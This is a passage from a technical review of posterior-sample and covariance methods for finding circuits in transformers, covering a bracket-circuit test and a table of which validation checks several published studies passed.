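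Posterior samples can also help test whether a component performs its proposed function. Ji and colleagues studied a head in the bracket circuit that was thought to read off the type of bracket needed. They recorded how eight sampled settings of its weights changed its output, then kept only the part of each change that lay along three directions distinguishing the four closing brackets. That part altered the predictions 67% as much as the full change, compared with 3–4% for 94 random directions. The sampled weight changes therefore mostly disturbed the head's proposed function. The evidence was much weaker on natural text (5% compared with 3%). For the MLP layer that turns the type into a closing bracket, the three directions did hardly better than 166 random ones (9% compared with 8%).

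### Which checks the published studies have passed

In the table, "no" includes checks a study doesn't report, and "failed" means the check gave an unfavourable result. Ji and colleagues found their circuit by ablation, so their row shows which checks are feasible, not how well covariance finds modules. None of the other studies ablated a group it had found from covariances.

| Study | Chains and settings | Null models | Training seeds | Selective ablation | Joint ablation | Reserved inputs |
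|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| *Embryology of a Language Model* | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wang and Murfet | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| *Interpreting Complexity* | Partly | Failed | No | No | No | No |
| Adam and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Gordon and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
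| Ji and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
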